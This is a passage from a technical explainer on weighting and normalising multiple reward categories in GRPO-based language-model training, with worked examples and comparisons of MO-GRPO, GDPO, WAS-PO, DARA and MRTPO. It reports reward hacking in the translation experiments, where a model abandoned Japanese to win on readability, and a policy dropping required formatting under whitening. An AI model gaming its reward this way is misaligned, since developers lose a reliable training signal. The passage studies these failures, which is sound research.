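
The variance of the total is 4 + 0.059 − 2 × 0.125 = 3.81, so its standard deviation is 1.95. The advantage is 1.0625/1.95 = +0.54, so the update makes the unsafe response more likely.

The difference comes from the effective weights, which are 2/1.95 = 1.02 for helpfulness and 0.242/1.95 = 0.12 for safety. Helpfulness counts about eight times as much as safety, although the developer gave them equal nominal weights. Under sum-then-normalise, the nominal weight on safety would have to exceed 2/0.9375, or about 2.13, before the update suppressed this response, and it would have to be 8.3 for the two categories to have equal influence.

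The sum-then-normalise advantage depends just as much on the units of each score. If the judge scored helpfulness from 0.1 to 1 instead of 1 to 10, with the same opinions, every helpfulness score would be divided by ten. The sum-then-normalise advantage would fall from +0.54 to −2.72, while the normalise-then-sum advantage would stay at −2.87.

Normalise-then-sum comes close to a veto on the lone unsafe response in this group. In a group of 16, a standardised score can be at most √15, or 3.87, from zero, and it gets that far only when the other 15 responses tie. The unsafe response scores −3.87 on safety, so with two equally weighted categories no helpfulness score can give it a positive advantage. This protection disappears when helpfulness has more weight than safety. At weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, the update reinforces the unsafe response if its helpfulness score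 is 1.66 standard deviations above the mean.

### When only one category varies

If every category except one is saturated within a group, the remaining category $k$ accounts for all the spread in the total. Then $\sigma_R=w_k\sigma_k$, so the effective weight of category $k$ is 1, whatever its nominal weight.

If four responses are equally safe and helpful but have style scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and style has a nominal weight of 0.01, sum-then-normalise gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. These are the same as if style were the only category. Normalise-then-sum gives 0.014, 0, 0 and −0.014. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation also keeps the advantages small, at 0.002, 0, 0 and −0.002.

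This probably accounts for one result that Girgis and colleagues report from a toy environment. An agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid towards a goal, and one tile in five is lava. The agent is rewarded for reaching the goal and penalised for stepping on lava, and the researchers varied the penalty's weight from 0 to 1. Under sum-then-normalise, the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, cut lava visits almost to the minimum. Under normalise-then-sum, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often.

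In many groups, especially early in training, perhaps none of the eight attempts reaches the goal. The goal reward is then constant, so a penalty with a weight of only 0.01 determines the entire update, at full strength. The same can happen in language-model training when one category is a rare success, such as a correct answer to a hard problem, and another varies on every prompt, such as length.

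### MO-GRPO and the correlation between reward and advantage

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) instead measures a category's influence by how strongly its reward correlates with the advantage across responses to a prompt. A category has little influence on which responses the update reinforces when this correlation is near 0, and practically determines them when it is near 1.

Their first theorem covers ordinary GRPO with unweighted rewards. The advantage is a shifted and rescaled copy of the total, so its correlation with reward $i$ equals the correlation between reward $i$ and the total:

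$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total. For uncorrelated rewards, the formula reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. The paper illustrates the problem with two simulated rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5. Their total has a standard deviation of √26, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, and the policy would learn almost entirely from the noisier reward.

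MO-GRPO, the proposed alternative, is normalise-then-sum with every weight equal to 1:

$$A^{\text{MO}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{std}(R_i)}$$

The rest of GRPO stays the same. The second theorem gives the correlation under this method, with $\rho_{ij}$ for the correlation between rewards $i$ and $j$:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i,A^{\text{MO}})=\frac{1+\sum_{j\neq i}\rho_{ij}}{\sqrt{K+\sum_{j}\sum_{l\neq j}\rho_{jl}}}$$

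If the rewards are all uncorrelated, the sums are zero and every category has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$, which is 0.71 for two categories and 0.50 for four. In the simulated example, both rewards now have a correlation of 0.71. With unequal weights applied after standardising, uncorrelated categories have correlations of $w_i/\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.92 and 0.39.

Both theorems assume an infinitely large group. With 8 or 16 responses, the means, standard deviations and correlations are estimates that change from group to group, so the equality holds only roughly and on average.

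Ichihara and colleagues conclude that all the rewards contribute evenly to the advantage. This is true for two categories, even correlated ones, because the formula gives both $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. With three or more, it can be far from true. Suppose a developer scores helpfulness, completeness and safety. Helpfulness and completeness correlate at 0.8, and each correlates with safety at −0.5. The formula's denominator is then √(3 − 0.4) = 1.61. Helpfulness and completeness each correlate with the advantage at 1.3/1.61 = 0.81, while safety correlates with it at (1 − 0.5 − 0.5)/1.61 = 0.

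When two responses are equally helpful and complete, the safer one still gets the higher advantage. But safer responses in this group tend to be less helpful and less complete, and these two closely related categories together outweigh safety, even when the standardised scores are weighted equally. To prevent this, a developer has to merge the overlapping categories or reduce their weights, which is another reason to check correlations before training.

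The remaining theoretical result is that replacing any reward $R_i$ with $a_iR_i+b_i$, for a positive $a_i$, leaves the order of the MO-GRPO advantages unchanged. The advantages themselves also stay the same, because subtracting the mean removes $b_i$ and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $a_i$. Neither GRPO nor Dr. GRPO has this property with several rewards. GRPO's advantages stay the same when the whole total is rescaled, but not when a single category is, as with the judge's scale in the 16-response example. MO-GRPO can therefore use scorers with unknown or inconsistent scales without tuning, but it doesn't determine which category matters more to the developer.

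### GDPO and its batch-wise step

The GDPO method of Liu and colleagues has the same core as MO-GRPO, with weights and one extra step:

1. For each prompt, the policy writes $G$ responses, and each scorer rates them all.
2. Within the group, the algorithm standardises each category's rewards separately, which gives $z_{k,i}$.
3. It multiplies each standardised score by the category's weight and adds: $A_i=\sum_k w_k z_{k,i}$.
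4. It pools these sums over all the prompts in the batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation plus a small constant.
5. The clipped GRPO update then uses the result as the advantage.

Step 4 keeps the size of the advantages stable as the number of categories grows. Four uncorrelated categories with weights of 1 produce sums with a standard deviation of √4 = 2, twice that of a single category. Subtracting the mean in this step has no effect, since each category's standardised scores already add up to zero within every group. The step then divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it doesn't change the balance between categories or between prompts. GRPO instead divides by $\sigma_R$, which differs from prompt to prompt. Liu and colleagues report that training occasionally failed to converge without step 4.

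Liu and colleagues object to sum-then-normalise because it loses information. They consider groups of two responses and two categories that each score 0 or 1, so each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2. Under the paper's $G-1$ convention, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the two totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. But a response that passes both checks when the other response passes neither is a clearer success than one that passes a single extra check, and Liu and colleagues argue that the update should reflect this.

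| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | Mean subtracted only | GDPO before the batch-wise step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | ∓0.71 | ∓0.5 | ∓0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | ∓0.71 | ∓1.0 | ∓1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | ∓0.71 | ∓0.5 | ∓0.71 |

GDPO separates the case of 0 and 2 because both categories favour the same response, so their standardised scores add up. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation separates it just as well. Liu and colleagues respond that with more responses or categories, dropping the division increases the number of distinct advantage values only modestly, whereas GDPO increases it a lot. They also found that dropping the division didn't improve training on a tool-calling task.

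Having more distinct values is weak evidence by itself, since the developer might not want the extra distinctions. In the paper's example with three responses, one category scores them 1, 1, 0 and the other scores them 0, 0, 1, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives three advantages of zero. With equal weights, GDPO also gives three zeros, because the second category's standardised scores are the exact negatives of the first's and they cancel. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but only the standardised scores within each category are non-zero, before they are combined.

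With three categories, GDPO can give different advantages to responses with equal totals. Suppose that, out of four responses, the first two pass only category one, the third passes only category two, and the fourth passes only category three. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all four an advantage of zero. With standard deviations that divide by $G$, GDPO's normalise-then-sum method gives the first two responses −0.15 each and the other two +0.15 each, because passing a check that few other responses pass earns a higher standardised score. If the developer values the three checks equally, the four responses are equally good and GRPO's zeros are correct. GDPO's advantages make sense if the developer wants to put extra weight on the checks that the policy currently passes least often.

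Normalise-then-sum also discards information. In groups of two, it preserves which response won each category but not by how much. In the sleeping-tablet example, response A wins on helpfulness and response B on safety, so A's standardised scores are +1 and −1 and B's are −1 and +1. With equal weights, both advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the pair. The raw sum favours B, which is ahead by 0.6 on safety and behind by only 0.5 on helpfulness. Larger groups keep more of the margins because their standardised scores reflect the distances between responses within each category.

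### The objection that normalising first changes the preference

Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) argue for the opposite order in a control engineering paper, *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*. They train a controller for a heavy-duty hybrid powertrain, not a language model. It has to balance six objectives, including reducing fuel use, battery ageing, catalyst ageing and nitrogen-oxide emissions, and finish each trip with the battery charge inside a narrow band. During training, the controller receives randomly drawn sets of weights for these objectives so that it can later follow whichever set an engineer chooses. The method works only if the controller optimises for the weights it was given.

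Their central proposition compares the two orders within a single group. Sum-then-normalise gives an advantage proportional to the weighted total's distance from its mean, so the raw costs keep their intended relative weights. Normalise-then-sum gives an advantage proportional to the same kind of distance under a different set of weights:

$$\tilde w_k=\frac{w_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j w_j/\sigma_j}$$

These distorted weights equal the intended ones only if every category with a non-zero weight has the same spread. If all the spreads differ, the weights stay the same only when one category has all the weight. If the largest spread is $\kappa$ times the smallest, each weight changes by at most a factor of $\kappa$ in either direction. But $\kappa$ depends on the current policy, so no one knows or controls it when choosing the weights.

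The 16-response example shows how much this can matter. Keep the helpfulness spread at 2 points and both nominal weights equal, and let the number of unsafe responses in the group vary:

| Unsafe responses out of 16 | Safety spread | Helpfulness points that offset one point of safety | Share of the raw-score weight on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.242 | 8.3 | 89% |
| 4 | 0.433 | 4.6 | 82% |
| 8 | 0.500 | 4.0 | 80% |

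The intended rate was one helpfulness point for one safety point. Under normalise-then-sum, the rate is at least four helpfulness points for one safety point in these groups, and it doubles as unsafe responses become rarer. If the policy then stops producing unsafe responses to this prompt, the safety scores have no spread, and safety's share drops from 89% to zero. These changes result from the policy's behaviour and not from any decision about safety, though a developer may like a rate that rises as failures become rare.

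A category that hardly varies presents the opposite problem. If 16 responses are about equally helpful and the judge's scores differ by a tenth of a point because of noise, standardising that category gives the noise as much influence as real differences would have. Sum-then-normalise keeps the noise's influence small, as long as another category varies more.

Rownak and colleagues also tested the choice by normalising before weighting in their own system. The final battery charge was then up to 0.3 percentage points above the permitted band, and the controller's behaviour varied little with the weights it received. This fits the theory, but they retrained the system only once. Changing the order also altered the balance between the six costs and the battery constraint, so the distorted weights may not fully explain the result.

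Girgis and colleagues got the opposite result in driving simulations. They trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan a car's path, with fixed weights on avoiding collisions, staying on the road, travelling in the right direction and a group of softer goals. On a driving score from 0 to 1, normalise-then-sum reached 0.49 with equal weights and 0.62 with weights tuned to the starting model's weaknesses, compared with 0.45 and 0.46 for sum-then-normalise. The model scored 0.65 before reinforcement learning, so training with these fixed weights lowered its score in all four cases.

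### Which order fits which scores

The two papers agree on the algebra. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that normalising first does not exactly preserve the original weighted objective, and Rownak and colleagues acknowledge that normalising last distorts each category's standardised influence. The papers disagree about what a weight means, and the answer depends on the scores.

Rownak and colleagues are right when the raw scores already share a meaningful scale. Their system uses fixed reference constants to convert every cost to a range from 0 to 1 before training begins. Some language-model rewards also combine scores whose relative scales were chosen deliberately. Standardising the safety and helpfulness parts of OpenAI's rule-based reward separately would discard its fitted weights. The log-sigmoid scores described earlier represent a joint probability only when their raw values are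 added.

The case for MO-GRPO and GDPO is stronger when the scores' scales are arbitrary, because there is then no reason to treat one point on one score as equal to one point on another. Most developers who combine a rule, a judge model and a Bradley–Terry reward model have scales like this. Standardising the scores to give them equal influence is at least a starting point that developers can describe and adjust.

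As a compromise, a developer can measure each category's typical within-group spread once, on responses from the starting model, then divide the scores by these constants and take the weighted sum. This puts the categories on a common scale while keeping the trade-off between them the same from prompt to prompt. The constants go out of date as the policy changes, but the developer decides when to update them. If the training code then divides by $\sigma_R$, a minor category can still dominate the advantage whenever the others are saturated, so subtracting only the mean suits this approach better.

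### Weights that cancel out

Normalise-then-sum makes it easy to set a weight that has no effect. Multiplying a category reward by a positive $w$ multiplies its distance from the mean by $w$ and its standard deviation by $w$ as well:

$$\frac{w\,r_{k,i}-w\,\bar r_k}{w\,\sigma_k}=z_{k,i}$$

Weights therefore affect the advantages only when applied after standardising. The size of a penalty doesn't matter when a score has only two levels, so a safety rule that gives 0 for a safe response and −100 for an unsafe one produces the same advantages as a rule that gives 0 and −1. With three or more levels, changing the relative gaps between them does change the standardised scores.

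Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) describe this problem in a realistic setting in *RVPO*. They trained language models on medical questions, each with 5 to 17 yes-or-no criteria. The dataset gives each criterion a priority, such as 1.0 for an essential one and 0.3 for an optional one. If 4 of 16 responses meet a criterion, each of the four gets a standardised score of 1.73, whether the raw reward was 1.0 or 0.3. So when the priorities are multiplied into the raw rewards, GDPO gives optional criteria the same weight as essential ones.

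Montero and colleagues compared the two placements with GDPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, scored on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics checked against physicians' preferences:

| Where the priorities enter | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Before standardising (no effect) | 0.198 | 0.026 |
| After standardising | 0.213 | 0.213 |

Applying the weights before standardising gave a much lower score at the end of training, and this wasn't just an unlucky run. Five such runs had an average final score of 0.022, with a standard deviation of 0.026. Only one run applied the weights after standardising, however, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. RVPO, the paper's own method, replaces the average over categories with a soft minimum. It did worse with the weights applied after standardising at all three settings tried, so weights that take effect don't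 necessarily help.

Scaling all the weights by the same factor usually does little to strengthen training. Under sum-then-normalise, the factor cancels, as it does for a single GRPO reward. In GDPO, it survives the sum over categories but cancels in the batch-wise step. In MO-GRPO with weights added, and in the variant that only subtracts the mean, doubling every weight doubles the advantages, but the optimiser usually removes most of the effect.

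Most language-model training uses an optimiser called AdamW. For each parameter, it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient, and then changes the parameter by roughly

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If every gradient doubles, $m$ doubles and so does $\sqrt v$, and the step stays the same size. AdamW also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, but it does this separately from the gradient, so the scale of the rewards has no effect on it.

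There are two main exceptions. One is the policy KL penalty, which doesn't grow with the weights, so doubling the advantages still has the same effect as halving $\beta$:

| Method | Advantages after doubling every weight | Effect relative to the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-then-normalise | Unchanged | None |
| GDPO | Unchanged | None |
| MO-GRPO with weights added | Doubled | Same as halving $\beta$ |
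| Sum and subtract the mean | Doubled | Same as halving $\beta$ |

The other exception is a change of scale partway through training. With common settings, $m$ reflects roughly the last ten updates, while $v$ reflects up to the last thousand. If the advantages suddenly double, $m$ adjusts quickly but $\sqrt v$ adjusts slowly, so the steps can be nearly twice as large for a while. In a run of 300 updates, like those of Montero and colleagues, this effect could last until the end. Rescaling the advantages across each batch before they reach the optimiser, as GDPO does, prevents it.

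## How well separate normalisation works, and what it leaves uncorrected

Standardising each category's scores before adding them, as MO-GRPO and GDPO do, makes that category's influence on the advantage more predictable but doesn't guarantee a better model. The MO-GRPO and GDPO papers each compare their method with ordinary GRPO.

### Translations without any Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues trained three models with about 3 billion parameters each to translate English into Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference translation. The other was jReadability, which estimates how easy a Japanese text is to read. The training texts came from the 2021–2023 editions of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, and the test texts came from the 2024 edition.

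A policy can learn to exploit both rewards, so the researchers also used an independent judge. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the same model before training, where 50% would mean no improvement. The table gives BLEURT first and readability second:

| Model | Before training | After GRPO | After MO-GRPO | GRPO win rate | MO-GRPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
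| Sarashina | 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.86 | 0.69 / 0.76 | 66.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.65 / 0.74 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 53.0% | 88.8% |
| Llama | 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.66 / 0.69 | 35.6% | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered BLEURT for all three models. In the most extreme case, Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. Given a passage about technology and working from home, it returned a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. After training with MO-GRPO, the same model answered in Japanese and scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT, although it garbled the phrase "working from home".

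The underlying fault was in the readability scorer, which gave high scores to text in the wrong language. A second experiment, on translation into Chinese, used a different readability scorer. After GRPO, 68.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. When the researchers added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, the share fell to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, and GRPO's win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Separate normalisation therefore seems most useful for protecting against scorer faults that nobody has noticed yet.

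Standardising within each group may not be necessary. Ichihara and colleagues also tried standardising each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, measured once on the 2021 data. This prevented the hacking too, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. That supports the compromise of dividing scores by constants measured before training, though the researchers warn that these statistics differ between kinds of text.

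The win rates call for some caution. Qwen's two scores hardly changed under MO-GRPO, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8% of the time. The judge must have responded to something that neither reward measures, and Ichihara and colleagues did no human evaluation.

Ichihara and colleagues also trained models to follow general instructions, using a reward model that tends to score long answers higher and a second reward for staying near a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left them at 5.51 and 0.44. They call staying close to the original model the best behaviour when two important rewards conflict, which seems generous because the training achieved almost nothing. The two rewards had equal weights, so their conflict probably cancelled most of the signal.

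### GDPO on tool calls, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. A format reward of 0 or 1 checked the layout of the output, and a correctness reward from −3 to 3 compared the call with a reference. The results are averages over five training runs, tested on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL):

| Model size | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
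|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3 billion | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3 billion | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3 billion | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

The 0% probably comes from the unequal reward ranges, since correctness spans 6 points and format only 1. Ordinary GRPO has the same imbalance, except in groups where all responses have the same correctness score, so format determines the whole update.

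For mathematics, one reward checked the answer and the other checked that the response stayed within 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, a difficult American competition exam:

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
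| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Neither method improved AIME accuracy on any of these models, but GDPO lost less accuracy and shortened the responses more. The 2024 exam has only 30 problems, so GDPO's lead on the two larger models is less than one problem.

Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer over-length responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. Part of the gap on the smallest model may come from GRPO becoming unstable late in training, because its correctness reward began to fall after about 400 of the 500 steps.

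On programming problems, Liu and colleagues first used two rewards, one for passing tests and one for short, correct solutions. GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. When they added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates were nearly the same, but GDPO produced fewer over-length responses and fewer bugs on all four benchmarks.

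In a summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Liu and colleagues write that GDPO consistently beats GRPO on correctness and formatting rules. Their results support this well for formatting and length, but less well for correctness.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Several later papers use GRPO and GDPO as baselines for new methods, so the two have been compared by people with less reason to favour GDPO. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tool-calling experiment before adding a new rule for changing the weights. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) repeated both tool calling and mathematics. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added database queries and instructions with several constraints. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju, 2026) trained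 a tool-calling model with two, three and four rewards.

| Source | Task and model size | GRPO accuracy | GDPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Tool calling, 1.5 billion | 32.55% | 33.82% |
| | Tool calling, 3 billion | 36.27% | 35.58% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Tool calling, 1.5 billion | 48.46% | 50.37% |
| | Tool calling, 3 billion | 52.57% | 53.66% |
| | Mathematics, 7 billion | 58.26% | 57.45% |
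| Zhai and colleagues | Database queries, 3 billion | 65.37% | 67.32% |
| | Database queries, 7 billion | 70.93% | 71.55% |
| | Instructions, 4 billion | 61.12% | 61.37% |
| Olaleye and colleagues | Tool calling, two rewards | 0.479 | 0.474 |
| | Tool calling, three rewards | 0.397 | 0.446 |
| | Tool calling, four rewards | 0.519 | 0.516 |

(Scores from different papers are not comparable, because the papers use different test procedures. The last three rows give an average accuracy score from 0 to 1.)

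GDPO is ahead in seven of the eleven rows, usually by less than two points. Its largest lead comes from a three-reward setting in which GRPO's results varied widely between runs. In the 3-billion-parameter result from He and colleagues, GDPO is behind by 0.69 points. They averaged over four evaluation runs, which reduces randomness in the testing but doesn't show how much the result would change if they retrained the model.

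On mathematics tasks, Zheng and colleagues found GRPO more accurate than GDPO on all three models after 50 training steps, while GDPO produced fewer over-length responses. GRPO also had the higher share of responses that were both correct and within the length limit. These results need not contradict those of Liu and colleagues, who trained for 500 steps and saw GRPO deteriorate towards the end.

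The benefit for formatting is clearer. In Zheng and colleagues' tool-calling runs, GDPO raised correct formatting from 81.01% to 97.11% on the smaller model and from 88.76% to 96.57% on the larger one. Most of the improvement came from multi-turn conversations.

The evidence is fairly good that separate normalisation helps a model meet a secondary requirement that it tends to miss under GRPO. Its effect on the main category is small and sometimes negative. All the models have 7 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the rewards came from programmatic checks. In a summarisation test by He and colleagues, a judge model scored quality and conciseness instead. GDPO averaged 18.80 out of 20 and GRPO 18.20, but the same judge supplied the training rewards. None of these experiments trained a model on safety and helpfulness together.

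### Overlapping categories count twice

Standardising the categories equalises their scales but leaves the correlations between them unchanged. If $C$ is the correlation matrix of the standardised scores, with entries $\rho_{jk}$, the covariance between the weighted sum and category $k$ is

$$w_k+\sum_{j\neq k}w_j\,\rho_{jk}$$

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.3, and their normalised scores have a correlation of 0.6. The combined reward's covariance with brevity is then 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, three times brevity's nominal weight, because rewarding accuracy also rewards brevity.

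Olaleye and colleagues try to remove this overlap with a method called WAS-PO. It multiplies the standardised scores by $C^{-1/2}$, an operation known as whitening, which turns them into uncorrelated components that stay as close as possible to the original categories. The weights then apply to those components. For two categories with weights $a\ge b$ and correlation $\rho$, this is equivalent to giving the standardised scores the weights

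$$\frac12\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}\pm\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

with the plus sign for the heavier category. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the second term grows without limit, so the lighter category's weight becomes negative unless $a=b$. This happens once $\rho$ exceeds $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$. At weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.72, and above it the policy earns a higher advantage for doing worse on the lighter category.

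Olaleye and colleagues saw this happen on school mathematics problems. Accuracy had a weight of 1 and format 0.3, and only correct answers could earn the format reward, so the two scores were nearly identical. At a correlation of 0.98, whitening changes the weights to 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format. During training, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising, because the policy had learned to give correct answers without the required wording.

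The effect was smaller on tool calling. With three rewards, WAS-PO's average training reward was 3.8% higher than GDPO's, and it was ahead in all seven paired runs. On held-out prompts, however, their accuracy scores did not differ significantly (0.438 for WAS-PO and 0.446 for GDPO). With four rewards, WAS-PO's training reward was 3.9% higher than GDPO's, but it scored about 0.03 lower on held-out prompts. With two rewards, it did worse than GDPO even during training.

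WAS-PO also standardises over the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group, so the runs with three or four rewards don't isolate the effect of whitening. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend the method for improving held-out accuracy. They also acknowledge that correlation needs no correction if the weights are meant to apply to the raw rewards. Merging near-duplicate categories avoids double counting without the risk of reversing one of them.

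### Categories that rarely vary contribute little

Zheng and colleagues call a category active in a group if the responses score differently on it. They measure its contribution to a batch by adding up its squared standardised scores, a total they call advantage energy. With a standard deviation that divides by $G-1$, the squares add up to $G-1$ in an active group and to zero in any other. If a batch has $B$ prompts and category $k$ is active on a fraction $\pi_k$ of them, its energy is

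$$E_k=B\,\pi_k\,(G-1)$$

For a pass-or-fail score with pass rate $p$, the probability that a group of $G$ responses is active is $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$. If 95% of responses to every prompt are safe and each group has four responses, a safety rule is active in only 19% of groups. A helpfulness judge whose scores always vary is active in all of them, so at equal weights safety has about a fifth of the energy of helpfulness.

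Their correction, Density-Aware Reward Aggregation (DARA), multiplies each category's standardised scores by

$$\min\left(w_{\max},\ \sqrt{\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_k}}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the activity of the most active category and $w_{\max}$ is a cap. In the safety example, the multiplier is $\sqrt{1/0.185}$, or about 2.3. Because this also strengthens penalties, a correct response that is too long can lose much of its credit. The main version of DARA therefore increases only positive scores.

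DARA mostly makes training faster. On tool calling, the format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps with DARA, compared with 19 with GDPO and 34 with GRPO. By step 100, the smaller model's accuracy was only slightly higher with DARA, at 50.59% for the main version and 51.17% for the symmetric one, compared with 50.37% for GDPO. In mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model took 50 to 56 steps with DARA to keep 99% of its training responses within the length limit, compared with 142 with GDPO.

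Faster learning of one category can still cost another. These are the averages over five mathematics benchmarks for the same model after 50 steps:

| Method | Accuracy | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.66% | 56.16% |
| GDPO | 57.45% | 6.82% |
| DARA, positive scores only | 58.31% | 3.73% |
| DARA, all scores | 55.96% | 1.09% |

A fixed length weight of 5 was not an adequate substitute for the main version. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reduced the share of over-length responses from 4.21% to 3.14% but lowered accuracy from 48.03% to 46.84%.

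Larger groups also make a category active more often. In the safety example, 16 responses per prompt would raise the category's activity from 19% to 56%. Zheng and colleagues tested group sizes from 4 to 32 while keeping the total number of responses constant. With GDPO, the model learned the format slowly and inconsistently in small groups but reliably in groups of 16 or 32, so a developer could try larger groups before adding new weights.

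DARA gives more weight to categories that rarely vary. He and colleagues would often adjust the weights in the opposite direction, giving less weight to categories that hardly vary, because standardising inflates the noise in them. In one of their examples with four responses, differences of 0.05 in a saturated category become standardised scores of ±1.41, while the only real success in the other category gets 1.73. Adding the two categories then ranks a response that benefited from the noise above the one that succeeded.

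Which of them is right probably depends on the scorer. If an exact rule finds one unsafe response in a hundred, that failure is real and justifies a strong update. If a judge model gives 8.9 to one response and 9.0 to the rest, the difference is more likely noise. DARA wouldn't necessarily amplify this difference, since it counts a category as active however small the differences are. Scoring the same responses repeatedly, as described earlier, can help a developer tell real differences from noise.

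### Every token gets credit for every category

GRPO and GDPO both apply a response's advantage equally to all its tokens. If a database query is correctly formatted but selects the wrong column, the penalty for the wrong result also applies to the formatting tokens, and the credit for formatting also applies to the tokens that name the wrong column. Those tokens can even get a positive advantage if the response scores well in other categories.

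Zhai and colleagues address this with Multi-Reward-to-Token Policy Optimization (MRTPO), which works as follows:

1. It computes each category's standardised score within the group, as GDPO does.
2. For each category, it writes down the information that the scorer uses, such as the required format, an error message or the reference query.
3. It runs the policy over the finished response twice, once with all this information in the prompt and once with that category's information removed.
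4. At each token, it measures how much the policy's predicted probabilities differ between the two runs. This gives the relevance $q_{k,t}$ of token $t$ to category $k$.
5. It multiplies the category's score at that token by $(1-\beta)+\beta\,q_{k,t}/\bar q_k$, where $\bar q_k$ is the average relevance over the response, and then adds the categories.

With $\beta=0.5$, the value used in the main experiments, a token with four times the average relevance gets a multiplier of 2.5 and an irrelevant token gets 0.5. The multipliers average 1, so each category keeps the same total credit over the response. (A cap limits the credit when several categories concentrate on the same tokens.)

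MRTPO raised average accuracy on database queries from GDPO's 67.32% to 68.60% with the 3-billion-parameter model, and from 71.55% to 73.15% with the 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's gain is less than the standard deviation of 1.66 points between GDPO's runs, but the larger model's gain is well outside the variation between runs. Accuracy on the larger model fell to 71.03% when the researchers randomly shuffled the multipliers within each response, so the benefit depends on giving credit to the right tokens.

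Results were mixed on prompts with 5 to 13 constraints. On a benchmark whose constraints did not appear in training, the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied rose by 2.4 points for one model and 3.2 for the other. On another benchmark, the second model's accuracy fell from 55.33% to 53.50%. On tool calling, MRTPO produced the required format in 97% of test cases after ten steps, compared with 2% for GDPO, but its final accuracy was close to GDPO's.

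These comparisons are not fully independent of the DARA results, because the two papers share several authors and report identical GRPO and GDPO scores for the smaller tool-calling model on single-turn tasks.

The extra runs over each response make a training step 10% to 20% longer. MRTPO also works only for categories whose scoring information can be written as text that changes the policy's predictions. Response length has no such information, so every token would still get the same credit for it. Zhai and colleagues have not tested the method on training rewards from a judge model, which many developers use to score helpfulness and style.

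## Setting fixed weights and strict priorities

The normalisation methods described so far affect how closely training follows a set of weights, but the developer still has to choose them. Fixed weights may be enough for categories that trade off smoothly. If one category must come first, as safety often does, the developer can instead build that priority into the reward or the advantage.

### From an acceptable exchange to a weight

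A practical way to choose weights is to start with how much of one category the developer would give up for a gain in another, and to finish by checking that the weights have an effect.

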